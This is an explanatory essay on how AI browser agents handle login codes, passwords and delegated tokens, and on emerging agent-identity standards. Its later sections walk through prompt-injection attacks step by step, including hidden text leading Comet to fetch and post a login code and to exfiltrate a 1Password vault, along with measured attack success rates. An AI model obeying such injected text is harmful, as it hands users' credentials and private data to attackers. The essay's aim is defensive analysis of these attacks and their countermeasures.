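The user owns the account and asked for the login, so the agent isn't entering the account against its owner's wishes. The user could also complete the login in a few seconds. The site sends the code to the user's own mailbox, and the agent types it into the same site. Copying the code is clerical work that people already delegate. An executive who asks an assistant to book flights expects the assistant to handle the airline's login code too. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* similarly calls the agents "an extension of you".

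Many useful errands also depend on a login. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the store then emails a code and the dot has to wait for the user to copy it, the user has delegated less than they thought. *How to Authenticate AI Web Agents*, a guide from Browser Use, whose software lets AI models operate browsers, argues that an agent that can't log in can't do the tasks people most want done, such as processing a return.

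The agent can often read the mailbox already. James Sun, who works on OpenAI's product team, has described asking a dot to look through email for meeting invitations that never reached the calendar, according to 凤凰网 (Ifeng). An agent with that access can also see any login code sent there, so supporters can say that letting it enter the code exposes no new secret. But entering the code does give the agent a new power, because the code opens an account outside the mailbox.

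The argument covers only entering a code for a login that the user requested. It doesn't justify requesting codes unprompted or relaying them to someone else, so a product that lets an agent enter codes needs some other way to prevent those actions.

### What changed for dots on 8 November

On 8 November 2026, Sun announced on social media that dots could now use login codes sent to a connected mailbox. When prompted, the user can allow a dot to use a code once or to fill in codes automatically from then on. Previously, dots left the user to enter the code, even when they had access to the mailbox. Ifeng's account of the announcement does not specify whether the model itself sees the code or separate software extracts it.

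The change applies only to codes in the connected mailbox, so it doesn't help with codes from an authenticator app. Texted codes and visual puzzles may still require the user to take over, and dots may fail to register new accounts on some sites.

Users soon asked how far "always allow" went. One wanted to know whether it could apply to a single site and account instead of every login. Ifeng reports no answer to that question, although Sun did tell someone who requested password manager support that the team was working on it. The scope matters because someone who grants continuing permission when a travel site keeps sending codes may not want that permission to cover their bank.

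The name is also confusing because, as Notebookcheck notes, the cloud browser has a separate "Always allow" setting for opening websites. A user who chose "always allow" for both websites and codes would no longer see two of the prompts that might alert them to an unexpected login.

Other users worried about privacy, because a mailbox also holds bills and work correspondence. Unlike a login code, a bank statement stays sensitive for years. Xcelcor notes that on personal plans, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" determines whether OpenAI can train on a dot's actions and on data from connected apps.

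Dots also have an Activity view that lists the steps they took. Xcelcor suggests checking it once a week, so someone who has granted continuing permission may not learn of a mistaken login until several days after it happened.

### Grok Bot's access to email and messages

Grok Bot, a persistent agent from xAI, could read login codes before dots could. Ifeng reports that it gets them from a connected Gmail or Outlook account, or from its own mailbox.

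xAI introduced that mailbox on 9 October. The announcement, quoted by Hall (2026), in *Grok Bot just got its own email address*, presents it as a way to "sign up for services, contact businesses for you, or schedule time". The quoted text doesn't mention login codes, although many services email one during sign-up.

A separate mailbox exposes less than the user's own. It contains only what people and sites send to the Bot, so an attacker who controlled the agent wouldn't find years of the user's correspondence or reset links for the user's other accounts. It doesn't help much with the user's existing accounts, because those accounts send codes to the user's address, and the Bot won't receive them unless the user forwards them.

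On 12 November Grok Bot gained access to apps on the user's Mac. *Grok Bot Can Now Read and Send Messages on Your Mac* (Quintet, 2026) describes a screen with a separate "Allow" button for each app. The Bot can search email and write drafts in Mail, and it can read and send messages in Messages. Many Macs also display the texts that arrive on their owner's iPhone, so this permission may let the Bot read texted codes, though Quintet doesn't mention them. Because each button covers a whole app, a user who wants the Bot to answer friends in Messages can't use the buttons to withhold the codes there.

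Meta filters codes out of Muse's email, but users can let 1Password fill in saved passwords and authenticator codes, so Muse doesn't need to see them.

### Services that store the key behind app codes

Some services for developers automate authenticator codes too. They store the app's secret key and calculate the codes themselves, so the login needs neither a phone nor a person.

Skyvern's *Password Credentials*, a help page from a company that automates website tasks, describes a simple arrangement in which one saved credential holds the username, the password and, optionally, the key. When a site requires a code, Skyvern calculates one and enters it. The company recommends this method over email and text because it is fully automatic. For emailed and texted codes, Skyvern waits until someone supplies the code or the customer's forwarding system delivers it.

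Browser Use uses placeholders to hide login details from the model. The developer gives the software a username, a password and a key, each under a made-up name, and the model's instructions contain only those names. When the model outputs a name to type into a page, the software types the real value instead or, for the key, a freshly calculated code.

Browser Use's cloud service can instead take both the password and the code from a 1Password vault, which the company calls "zero-touch login". The developer connects the vault in advance and can restrict the agent to listed domains. Some other 1Password integrations require a person to take part. 1Password for Claude requires a fingerprint, and Browserbase sends a 1Password prompt to the user's device each time.

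Some of these methods show the code to the agent. In one example from Browser Use's guide, a tool fetches the code from 1Password and returns it to the agent as text. In another, a tool returns the whole text of the email containing the code.

Rival services protect credentials in other ways. Steel blurs login fields as soon as it has filled them, so an agent working from screenshots can't read them. Kernel retrieves credentials from 1Password at each login and doesn't store them itself.

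Storing the key also changes what the code proves. A code from an app on a phone is evidence that the person logging in has the phone. If the key is stored in a database beside the password, the code is evidence only of access to the database. The key is then something like a second password, because it is a fixed string that works until somebody replaces it.

Some services let an agent skip the login. Browser Use can copy the cookies from a user's Chrome browser to a remote one, and websites then treat the agent as the signed-in user. Browserbase offers a similar feature and lets the user choose which domains' cookies to copy. An agent set up this way needs no code until the session ends, so a ban on reading codes wouldn't keep it out of the user's accounts.

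### AWS Security Agent's forwarding address

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has built a narrower system for penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises an attempt to break into its own application. The tester has to log in to examine the pages behind the login. AWS (2026) said on 6 August that its Security Agent previously could not test applications that email a code or link, because it could not receive the message.

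AWS now generates a separate forwarding address for each credential used in a test. The customer adds a rule in their email service that sends the application's login messages to that address. The agent reads the forwarded message and submits the code or link. The agent doesn't need to open the customer's mailbox, and AWS doesn't store a password for it.

Forwarding only the messages the customer chooses lets the agent see far less than connecting a whole inbox would. Using a separate address for each credential also makes it easier to keep the codes for different logins apart. Much depends on the forwarding rule, however, because one that matched only the sender might also forward password resets or private notices from the same application.

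The permission is also easier to interpret in this setting because the organisation has asked for the test and chosen the application and the credentials. A consumer's agent encounters sites and requests that the user didn't anticipate, so the same design would need a new rule for each site. The design would suit a few regular logins better than an open-ended errand.

### When one agent holds both factors

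The main objection is that if one agent can use both authentication factors, an attacker who controls the agent can log in without anything else.

The same failure happens to people when no agent is involved. Krebs on Security's *How 1-Time Passcodes Became a Corporate Liability* (2022) describes a campaign against employees of customer support and outsourcing firms. A fake login page collected each victim's password and then the one-time code. The attackers received both in real time and logged in to the employer's real site as that employee. The second factor failed because the victim entered it on the same fake page as the password.

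A rough calculation shows how much an agent can matter. Let p be the chance that an attacker steals the password in some ordinary way, q the chance of separately obtaining the code, and c the chance of gaining control of an agent that can use both. If these are independent and c is small, the chance of a break-in is about

c + p × q

If p and q are each one per cent, as in the earlier example of a stolen password and phone, a c of one in 1,000 raises the total from one in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. The numbers are invented, but the structure holds for any small values. A stronger password or a safer way to deliver codes reduces only the second term. Once c is larger than that term, most of the remaining risk comes from the agent.

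Two-factor login remains as useful against anyone who doesn't control the agent, so people who let an agent handle their codes should still leave it on.

The objection became more pressing for dots on 2 December, when they became able to sign in with saved logins. A dot that already had permission to use emailed codes could now complete both steps of a login, although the user still has to approve the saved login. If the user has chosen to always allow codes, that approval may be the only step a person performs.

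### Which replies restore independence

Supporters of delegation can answer that the agent's permission should be narrow. The AWS forwarding address narrows it, as would an "always allow" setting limited to one site and account. A narrow permission protects the user's other accounts, but it doesn't restore the independence of the two factors for the permitted account, because the agent can still supply both. For example, if the agent never receives the bank's codes, an attacker who controls the agent and has learned the bank password still lacks the second factor. Browser Use's list of allowed domains is weaker in this respect because it limits where the agent can go but not which codes it can read in a connected mailbox.

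Another reply is to store the secrets separately, with the password in a vault and the codes in a mailbox. This helps against a thief who breaks into only one of them, but not against an attacker who controls an agent with access to both.

Splitting the work between two agents restores independence only if an attacker who takes over one can't reach what the other holds. Grok Bot doesn't meet that condition. Citing xAI's documentation, *A deep dive into Grok Bot* (Copes, 2026) explains that all of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, including its cookies, signed-in sessions and command-line credentials. Giving the password to one Bot and the mailbox to another would therefore add little protection. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending appeared in the company's workplace chat after agents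 shared one cloud computer.

The factors are independent again if one of them requires something the agent can't operate. A Skyvern customer who stores the password there but supplies each emailed code by hand keeps the factors separate, but loses that protection by setting up automatic forwarding. A fingerprint prompt on the user's phone can also keep them separate if the user reads it. One-time permission for a dot to use a code is almost as protective, since an attacker would also have to get the user to approve a request. All three methods interrupt the user, which delegation was meant to avoid.

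The remaining reply is to delegate codes only for accounts where a break-in would do little harm. Xcelcor recommends starting with such a site and leaving the bank for later. This doesn't make the factors any more independent, but it limits the damage, which may be enough for a newsletter or library account. However, if the agent gets the library's codes by reading the user's main inbox, the user has exposed the whole inbox for a library login. Delegating codes for a low-value account is much easier to justify when they arrive at a separate address.

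## The view that an agent should sign in with credentials of its own

Takeover, password managers and delegated codes all leave the agent working inside the user's own session. Supporters of a fourth view want the agent to have credentials that identify it as an agent, name the person it works for and limit what it can do.

### An agent that looks exactly like its user

When an agent logs in with a user's password and one-time code, the site's records show that the user logged in. If the agent then cancels the wrong booking, those records don't show whether the user or the agent did it. OpenAI's Activity view lists a dot's steps for the user, but the site has no access to that list.

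The site also can't set stricter rules for the agent, such as letting it view bookings but not cancel them. Maria can't cut off the agent's access without disrupting her own, because she has to end the session and, if the agent's software kept her password, change it.

*Back to the Future*, a blog post by two NIST identity specialists dated 27 August 2026, calls credential sharing a bad idea "in all contexts". They are most concerned about finance and health records, where people may later need to prove who authorised a transaction. They want agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. Without that tie, a site could tell that an agent was signing in, but not whose account to open.

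### How delegated access works

Delegated access is permission for software to act for a user without the user's password, limited in scope and time. The usual standard is OAuth 2.0, which people already use when they let one app read their data in another. Maria could let an agent look for a free afternoon in her calendar this way.

The agent's software sends Maria to a consent page on the calendar service's own site, which names the agent and the access it requests. She signs in there herself, with a passkey if she has one, and approves. The site sends her browser back with a single-use authorization code, which the software exchanges for an access token, a string that represents the permission she gave.

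The software attaches this token to every request. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine, is still valid and covers the request, then answers or refuses. To avoid sending Maria back to the consent page every hour, the service may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens until she withdraws her permission.

Maria gives her password and second factor only to the calendar service. In effect, she takes over once at the start instead of at each login. The agent usually sends the token to an interface built for software instead of operating the website, so the method works only with services that have such an interface.

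### A token that names both the user and the agent

An ordinary OAuth token is issued to one piece of software, which becomes a problem when an assistant passes part of the work to another agent. Token exchange, a standard from 2020, deals with this. As Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, explains, software trades one token for another that carries both a subject, the person on whose behalf it acts, and an actor, the party doing the work. Maria's scheduling agent might hold this one:

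| Field | Value | What the calendar service learns |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maria | Whose calendar to open |
| Actor | Maria's scheduling agent | Whom to record as having acted |
| Audience | The calendar service | That the token is meant for this service |
| Permission | Read events | Which requests to accept |
| Expiry | 3 p.m. today | When to stop accepting it |

If the agent requests Tuesday's events, the service returns them. If an attacker uses hostile text in a meeting invitation to get the agent to try changing the account's recovery address, the service refuses because the token covers only reading events, whether or not the model notices the trick. In Maria's own session, the same agent could open the settings page, and the attacker could redirect her password resets unless an extra check by the site stopped the change.

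Maria can also remove the agent from her account settings while her phone and laptop stay signed in.

With the token, the agent can still read every event, including medical appointments, and hostile text may lead it to send them elsewhere. A token for reading email would be more dangerous, because the mailbox may hold password reset links for her other accounts.

Token exchange can also produce a token that names only the user, so the site again can't tell the agent from the user. The standard helps sites only if they require the token to name the agent too.

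Businesses are further ahead than consumers. Employers usually run a central login system for staff, and a newer extension of OAuth lets that system control which applications an agent may reach. Ganesan reports that business login providers have adopted this extension for agents. FusionAuth, which sells login software to companies, added token exchange in version 1.70 for agents that act for those companies' customers.

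### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. In November 2026 Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed tying an agent's credentials to hardware, as passkeys do for people. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys unattended because each use requires a human gesture.

The design treats the model, and every program it starts, as untrusted. A separate program called the authenticator holds the private keys in a security chip or, in the cloud, in a protected part of the processor. The runtime, the software that launches the agent, controls the agent's network connections.

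To register with a service, the authenticator creates a key pair that works only with that service. The user then reads a plain-language description of a *mandate*, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date. The user signs the mandate with their own passkey. The service links the agent's public key to the user's account as a separate credential, which the user can cancel without affecting their own login.

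When the agent later wants to do something, the authenticator checks the mandate and, in simplified form, returns

signature = Sign( agent's key, challenge + site address + action + mandate + counter )

The runtime supplies the address from the live connection, so the model can request an action but can't choose which site the signature is for. If hostile text lures the agent to a lookalike site, the agent has no key for that site. The counter rises with every signature, so if it fails to rise, someone may have copied the key, and the service cancels the credential.

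The service receives details of which agent is calling, for whom and under which mandate, and whether a person approved this particular action. It also receives a grade for how well the key is protected, from 0 for a key held in ordinary software to 3 for hardware that also isolates the agent's code. For example, a software registry could require grade 2 and human approval before anyone publishes a package. If every check passes, the service issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

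Ganesan considers attackers who write text the agent reads, run malicious code on the same computer, operate a fake server or tamper with the agent's cloud software. He works through five real incidents and judges that his design would have blocked three and contained two. In one of them, from 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The developers' tools had stored the credentials in files that any program on the machine could read, and those files would not have existed under Ganesan's design.

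These are Ganesan's own judgments about his design. He has not built a full version, measured its speed, tested whether people can use it or formally proved its security. He also identifies a weak point on ordinary laptops. The chip stops anyone from copying a key, but most desktop systems can't certify which program requested a signature. The authenticator has to check that in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check.

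The proposal is also aimed mainly at coding agents. Ganesan explains how it would connect to code repositories, cloud services and programming interfaces, but not to an ordinary web sign-in page. A computer-use agent on a travel site would gain nothing from it until the site changed how it accepts logins.

### The state of the standards

On 28 April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced a working group on agent authentication. The working group's chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, according to Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive. OpenAI is therefore helping to design a replacement for shared credentials while its dots enter emailed codes and use saved logins.

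The group wants to let users authorise an agent by a phishing-resistant method and let services verify cryptographically that the agent acts for that user. A second group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, is working on payments, starting from designs that Google and Mastercard contributed. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists planned results, including technical extensions and best practices, but no finished specification. In August, NIST described FIDO's work on credentials for agents as "still in early phases". In September, Shikiar wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody yet had a reliable way to confirm who was behind an agent's transaction.

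NIST is further from a finished result. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In response to a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned of a gap between the detailed control people expect over agents and what organisations have deployed. NIST has since published the August post and a second in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), and plans further publications.

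The project leaves out much of what consumers need. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the concept paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project doesn't cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. An online shop is likely to regard a customer's agent as one of these.

### A separate mailbox for the agent

Some of the benefits don't require a new standard. The separate email address that Bell describes for Muse keeps the agent out of the user's main inbox, and it could also serve as a simple identity. Many calendar and document services let an owner give another person's address view-only access to an item. If Maria shared her calendar with her agent's address, the agent could have its own account, with its own password and login codes. The service would record the agent's visits separately, and Maria could stop sharing at any time.

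The agent would still appear on the service as an ordinary guest, with nothing to show that it was software or that Maria was responsible for it. Shops and banks rarely let customers invite a guest with limited rights. Meta's filter might also interfere with sign-in if it removes login codes from the new address, as it does from connected inboxes. Anyone who learns the address can send hostile text straight to the agent.

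### Replacing the emailed code with a signed token

Google's proposed Email Verification API would make some emailed codes unnecessary. Sites often email a code only to check that a new customer controls the address they typed. Under the proposal, if the user is logged in to a participating webmail service in a participating browser, the service and the browser together create a signed token and place it in a hidden field of the site's form (Nash, 2026, *The Future of Email Verification*). The site then checks the token instead of sending an email.

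An agent filling out the form then doesn't need to open the inbox or copy a code, which it might enter in the wrong place. But the token shows only that the browser is logged in to the mailbox, not whether Maria or her agent is using it. An agent in a remote browser could benefit only if someone had logged that browser in to Maria's mail, which would expose her whole inbox just to avoid handling one code.

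The API is still an experiment. Nash, who works for the email company Resend, points out that many people read their mail in a separate app and aren't logged in to their email account in their browser. Those people would still need codes.

Another early proposal, for emailed codes, would add a machine-readable line to each email, giving the code and the address of the site it is for. Text messages can already carry the same information, and Chrome offers to fill in a code from one only if the address matches the site the user is on. The address links the code to its site, which a bare six-digit code does not do, but this protects against a misdirected code only if the browser fills it in. An agent that reads the message itself can still type the code anywhere. No email program reads the new line yet, and Nash cautions that the draft may never become a standard.

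### Most websites issue no such tokens

A practical objection is that an agent can't present a token to a site that doesn't issue any. Even services built for agents often don't issue them. Ganesan cites an analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. Of these, 88 per cent needed credentials, but only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, while 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. OAuth is probably rarer still among ordinary shops and clinics, which have built nothing for agents.

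Supporters can answer that an agent should use tokens where they exist and one of the other methods elsewhere. This works only if the agent has no other way into the same account that gives it broader access. If Maria's agent holds a read-only token for her calendar but can also use her saved login, hostile text can lead it to log in as Maria and bypass the read-only limit.

NIST concedes that consumer services are the harder case, because a company has little control over the agents its customers choose. It expects people to go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. At present, typing a password into an existing form is easier, but someone has to deal with any problems it causes.

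### Tokens leak too

A stolen token can do as much harm as a stolen password if it grants the same access. In a 2025 case that Ganesan describes, no token was stolen, but hostile text in a public software project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish their contents. The agent had a proper token, which covered every project the user could reach. This arrangement relied on the agent to use its wide access only for the task at hand, and it did not.

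NIST acknowledges that adopting modern standards doesn't by itself produce narrow permissions. A developer who wants a product to work the first time will request broad access, and a user in a hurry will approve it. Kim and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which access to more sensitive data lets an agent do more but increases the damage from a breach.

Two newer extensions of OAuth can reduce the harm. One can describe a permission in detail, such as access to one named calendar instead of all of them. The other ties the token to a key held by the agent's software, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidance for organisations on keeping tokens away from attackers. A hijacked agent that holds both the token and the key can still misuse them, so the narrow permission remains the more important protection.

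Tokens are still safer than passwords if they leak. A one-hour token for reading a calendar will have expired by the time a thief finds it in yesterday's log.

### A named agent is easy to turn away

A site can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself. A shop could admit its own assistant and reject every rival, or charge agents for access that people get free. Whether sites may do this is a separate dispute, but the possibility gives users and makers of agents a reason not to let their agents identify themselves.

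A site that can identify agents also has options other than refusing them. It could let an agent check an order but not place one, or require the customer's approval for purchases above a certain price. A site that can't tell agents from people has to guess, and will sometimes lock out customers by mistake. But if sites mostly refuse agents that identify themselves, people will go back to giving agents their own passwords, and sites will no longer know which visitors are agents.

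A permanent identity could also let companies track the agent's owner. Ganesan warns that the evidence a security chip produces about itself may let different services recognise the same device. His design passes on only the grade, which he considers a partial remedy. He leaves for future work a method for proving an agent's status without making it recognisable across sites.

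## Can hostile text make an agent hand over a code?

When users let an agent read login codes, they trust it to use the codes only for logins they want. Prompt injection undermines that trust because, if text on a web page can steer the model, whoever wrote the text can use every permission the agent has, including the permission to read codes. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an engineering post on securing agents, tells designers to assume that an attacker can use injected text to make an agent do anything it can do at its user's request.

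The four views differ in how much the user loses if hostile text steers the agent. Takeover, brokers and narrow tokens limit what a steered agent can reveal or do, but an agent with access to the mailbox can reveal any code that arrives there. Supporters of delegated codes therefore need either a model that hostile text can't steer or a limit outside the model that still holds when the model is steered.

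### A login code taken from a mailbox

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) describes a demonstration in which hostile text got Perplexity's browser, Comet, to give away a login code. A user opened a Reddit post and asked Comet to summarise the page. A comment contained instructions that the user couldn't see, and Comet followed them without further input. It looked up the email address of the user's Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then log in to the account.

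Each stage relied on an assumption that is reasonable when a person operates the browser:

| What Comet did | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|
| Read the page | Text on a page is something to summarise, not a command |
| Went to other sites | A request for a summary leads only to reading that page |
| Requested a login code | Whoever requests a code from the user's browser wants to log in |
| Opened the mailbox | Only the owner reads mail in a signed-in account |
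| Posted a reply | Users know what they are posting |

The first failure made the others possible. Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request.

Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading a page from a different origin, meaning a different combination of protocol, host name and port. The policy didn't stop Comet from getting into Gmail because Comet didn't use a script. It opened the mailbox as the user would, in a browser where the user was already signed in.

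The agent requested the code and relayed it to the attacker, who then had to enter it. Controlling only where the agent enters codes would therefore not have prevented the theft. The attack depended on access to the mailbox, which Comet had because the user was signed in to Gmail. The stolen code was enough to log in to Perplexity, which required no password.

Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a fix. Brave, the browser company where Chaikin and Sahib worked, retested it the next day and found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then tested again, found that Comet still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack, and reported the problem to Perplexity again.

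Brave was building its own agent, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a rival's flaw, but the problem wasn't limited to Comet. On his own website, Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed the whole industry was at risk. In June 2026 the security company LayerX got all six AI browsers it tested to leak data. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when Horne (2026) reported it in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*.

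### A password vault left unlocked

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, published in 2026, describes an attack on the same browser, Comet, with a more valuable target: the user's 1Password vault. Perplexity and 1Password had announced a partnership in September 2025 that brought 1Password's extension into Comet. In the demonstration, the user asked Comet to deal with a calendar invitation that contained hostile text. Comet opened the user's vault on 1Password's website, displayed a saved password and sent it, with the username, to a server outside the user's control.

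The researchers also got Comet to change the 1Password account's password and send out its Secret Key, which 1Password requires when someone signs in on a new device. An attacker with both could take over the account and everything stored in it. The user saw only an ordinary reply about the calendar.

The attack worked because 1Password's extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website. It didn't depend on a software bug. The Secret Key is a good defence against a thief on another computer who has learned the password, but it didn't stop an agent already inside the account, where the key was available.

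The result shows that a broker, which hides a password from the agent while filling it into a login form, helps only if the agent can't open the vault and read the password there. A second factor on the 1Password account would have stopped the attacker from logging in afterwards, but it wouldn't have stopped Comet from copying individual passwords out of the open vault.

Zenity reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but on 30 January 2026 it published an advisory and added protective settings. Users can turn off automatic sign-in to the 1Password website and make the extension ask before it fills a password. On 13 February Perplexity improved its detection of such attacks, made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation, and let customers block the agent from sites they choose.

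Much of this protection depends on settings that are off by default. Users who kept the defaults got better detection and more confirmations, but the vault still unlocked and signed in as before. Zenity Labs considers the site block the strongest of Perplexity's measures because it works even when the model is fooled, but users have to add each sensitive site themselves.

According to the Russian security news report *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026), Zenity has since grouped attacks of this kind under the name PleaseFix and presented them at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

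### How often such attacks succeed

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often it does. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to measure how often. The researchers set up a travel website, posted hostile comments and images on it, and asked four agents (OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator) to do ordinary tasks such as summarising a page.

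Their nine classes of attack included stealing credentials, extracting private information, copying local files, turning on the camera or microphone, and acting in the user's accounts without permission. Others redirected the agent to a phishing page, made it return false information, stopped its task early or trapped it in a loop. In one demonstration, Do Browser revealed a Facebook password that the browser had autofilled.

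The success rates came from further tests with Browser Use, including runs on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Phishing and denial-of-service attacks succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time, and attacks that copied files or posted on social media succeeded 80 to 100 per cent. The researchers sometimes reworded an attack to make it work.

Operator was harder to mislead. It posted an unwanted comment after its user said they were taking a coffee break and asked it to handle the task "end-to-end", but it was much more likely to ask first without that wording. Users who delegate logins also want the agent to work independently, which may make it less likely to check with them when it should.

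These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a newer measurement in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected hostile text that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026, and tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. The original text, copied unchanged, succeeded on between 0.5 and 4 per cent of tasks. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, whose browser was the target of both demonstrations above.

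The researchers then let other AI models revise each failed attack in response to what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in all. At least one attempt worked on 31 per cent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 per cent against the other five.

Some of those attacks only made the agent give a wrong answer. Stealing a code usually requires the agent to take an action, such as posting a message, so the figures for attacks that changed something in an application are a better guide to that risk. They were 8 per cent for Sonnet 5, 29 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 59 to 91 per cent for the rest.

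A real attacker may not get 64 attempts against the same person, but could practise first on their own copy of the agent. Newer models do better on some fixed tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that attacks written by people succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against some models, but that these models may remain vulnerable to attacks that adapt.

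### Why spotting an attack isn't enough

One defence is to have a model check each page for hostile instructions, but Chen and colleagues found that this can raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of the general models they tested for detection, wrongly flagged 14 to 15 per cent of harmless pages. A small detector trained for the job wrongly flagged 1 to 7 per cent and detected attacks more accurately overall.

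A model may also obey an attack that it can recognise. Each model received the same page twice, once with a request to look for an attack and once as part of an ordinary task. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed the hostile text during the task, it had correctly flagged that page in the separate check.

Training against injection can lower the risk further, but the model that reads the hostile text still decides whether to hand over the code. The defences below instead limit what that model can see, where it can go or what it can send.

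### Separating the user's request from the page

Chaikin and Sahib recommend that the browser clearly separate the user's instructions from the page and always treat the page as untrusted. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a blog post responding to theirs, Willison (2025) objects that nobody has demonstrated a reliable way to make a model tell the two apart. He strongly suspects that an AI browser extension can't be made safe.

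One way around the objection is to use two models. A *planning model* chooses actions based on the user's request and never sees the page. A *quarantined model* reads the page but can't act. It stores what it finds under a label, such as "item 3", which the planning model can use without seeing the text. Hostile text may still corrupt item 3, but it can't directly make the planning model open the mailbox.

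The design works well when the planner can choose the steps in advance, but in web tasks the next step often depends on what the page contains. If the planner has to read item 3 to decide where to click, hostile text can reach it again.

Chrome uses a looser form of the separation. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a second model that reviews each action before the browser carries it out. The critic receives the user's goal and a description of the proposed action, but not the unfiltered page. If the user asked for a summary and the agent proposes to open Gmail, the critic should reject that action.

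Hostile text can't reach the critic directly, but the critic still relies on judgement. Its job is harder if the user asked the agent to log in somewhere, because opening the mailbox and reading a code then fit the request. The critic has to detect that the code is going to the wrong place.

### Restricting which sites the agent can use

A simpler limit is to keep the agent away from sites its task doesn't require. Summarising a Reddit post doesn't require a mailbox, so confining Comet to Reddit would have stopped the attack before Comet could look up the account or read the code. Chaikin and Sahib similarly suggest that browsers should separate agent browsing from ordinary browsing and give the agent as few permissions as possible.

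Chrome's design keeps two lists of sites for each task. The agent may read sites on the first list, and may read, click and type on sites on the second. A separate check, which doesn't see untrusted web content, decides whether to add a site that the agent requests. Chrome also limits addresses that the model generates to known public ones, because a web address can carry private information to a server.

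When Parker wrote in December 2025, Chrome had implemented only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still presented site restriction as one of three main protections, along with the critic and human approval. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in through Google Password Manager.

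The risk varies widely among other browsers. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a study of seven AI browsers, found that in the least restrictive ones, an attacker whose injection succeeded could use the agent to steal content from other sites. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in the study, but also the least capable. The University of Washington reports that Perplexity and OpenAI declined the researchers' report.

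Restricting which sites an agent can access doesn't solve the problem of emailed codes, because the agent needs both the mailbox and the site to log in. Once it has access to both, hostile text on the site could lead it to reveal other things from the mailbox. Permissions also need to be set for separate actions on the same site, since an agent that needs to read a forum may not need to post there.

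*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) addresses that last point by restricting parts of a page instead of whole sites. The software hides content and disables buttons that the task doesn't need. An agent ordering a bow tie, for example, can't use the button that leads to account settings. In the main tests, this reduced the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 29.9 to 26.6 per cent.

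Prismata uses a model to decide which buttons are in scope. It normally shows the model only the button and the page structure around it, not the reviews or comments where hostile text is likely to be. Prismata can't stop an attack that uses only permissions the task needs. For example, an agent asked to log in with an emailed code must be able to get the code and type it.

### Tracking where information may go

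Information-flow control restricts what an agent can do with data after reading it. In Microsoft's description, software labels each piece of data with how far it can be trusted and who may read it, and the labels stay with the data as the agent copies, combines or rewrites it. Before the agent acts, the software checks the labels and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. The model can't change the labels, so the check still works even if hostile text misleads it.

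Suppose Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures, then one from Marco, who asks about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first message, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Anything the agent writes after reading both may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send Marco the reply without Alex's approval. This prevents an honest mistake as well as an attack.

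A simpler version labels data only with the site it came from. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SOPGuard, which asks the user before an agent writes data from one site into another. It eliminated violations in their tests and added 2 to 6 per cent to running time. This follows the recommendation in Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

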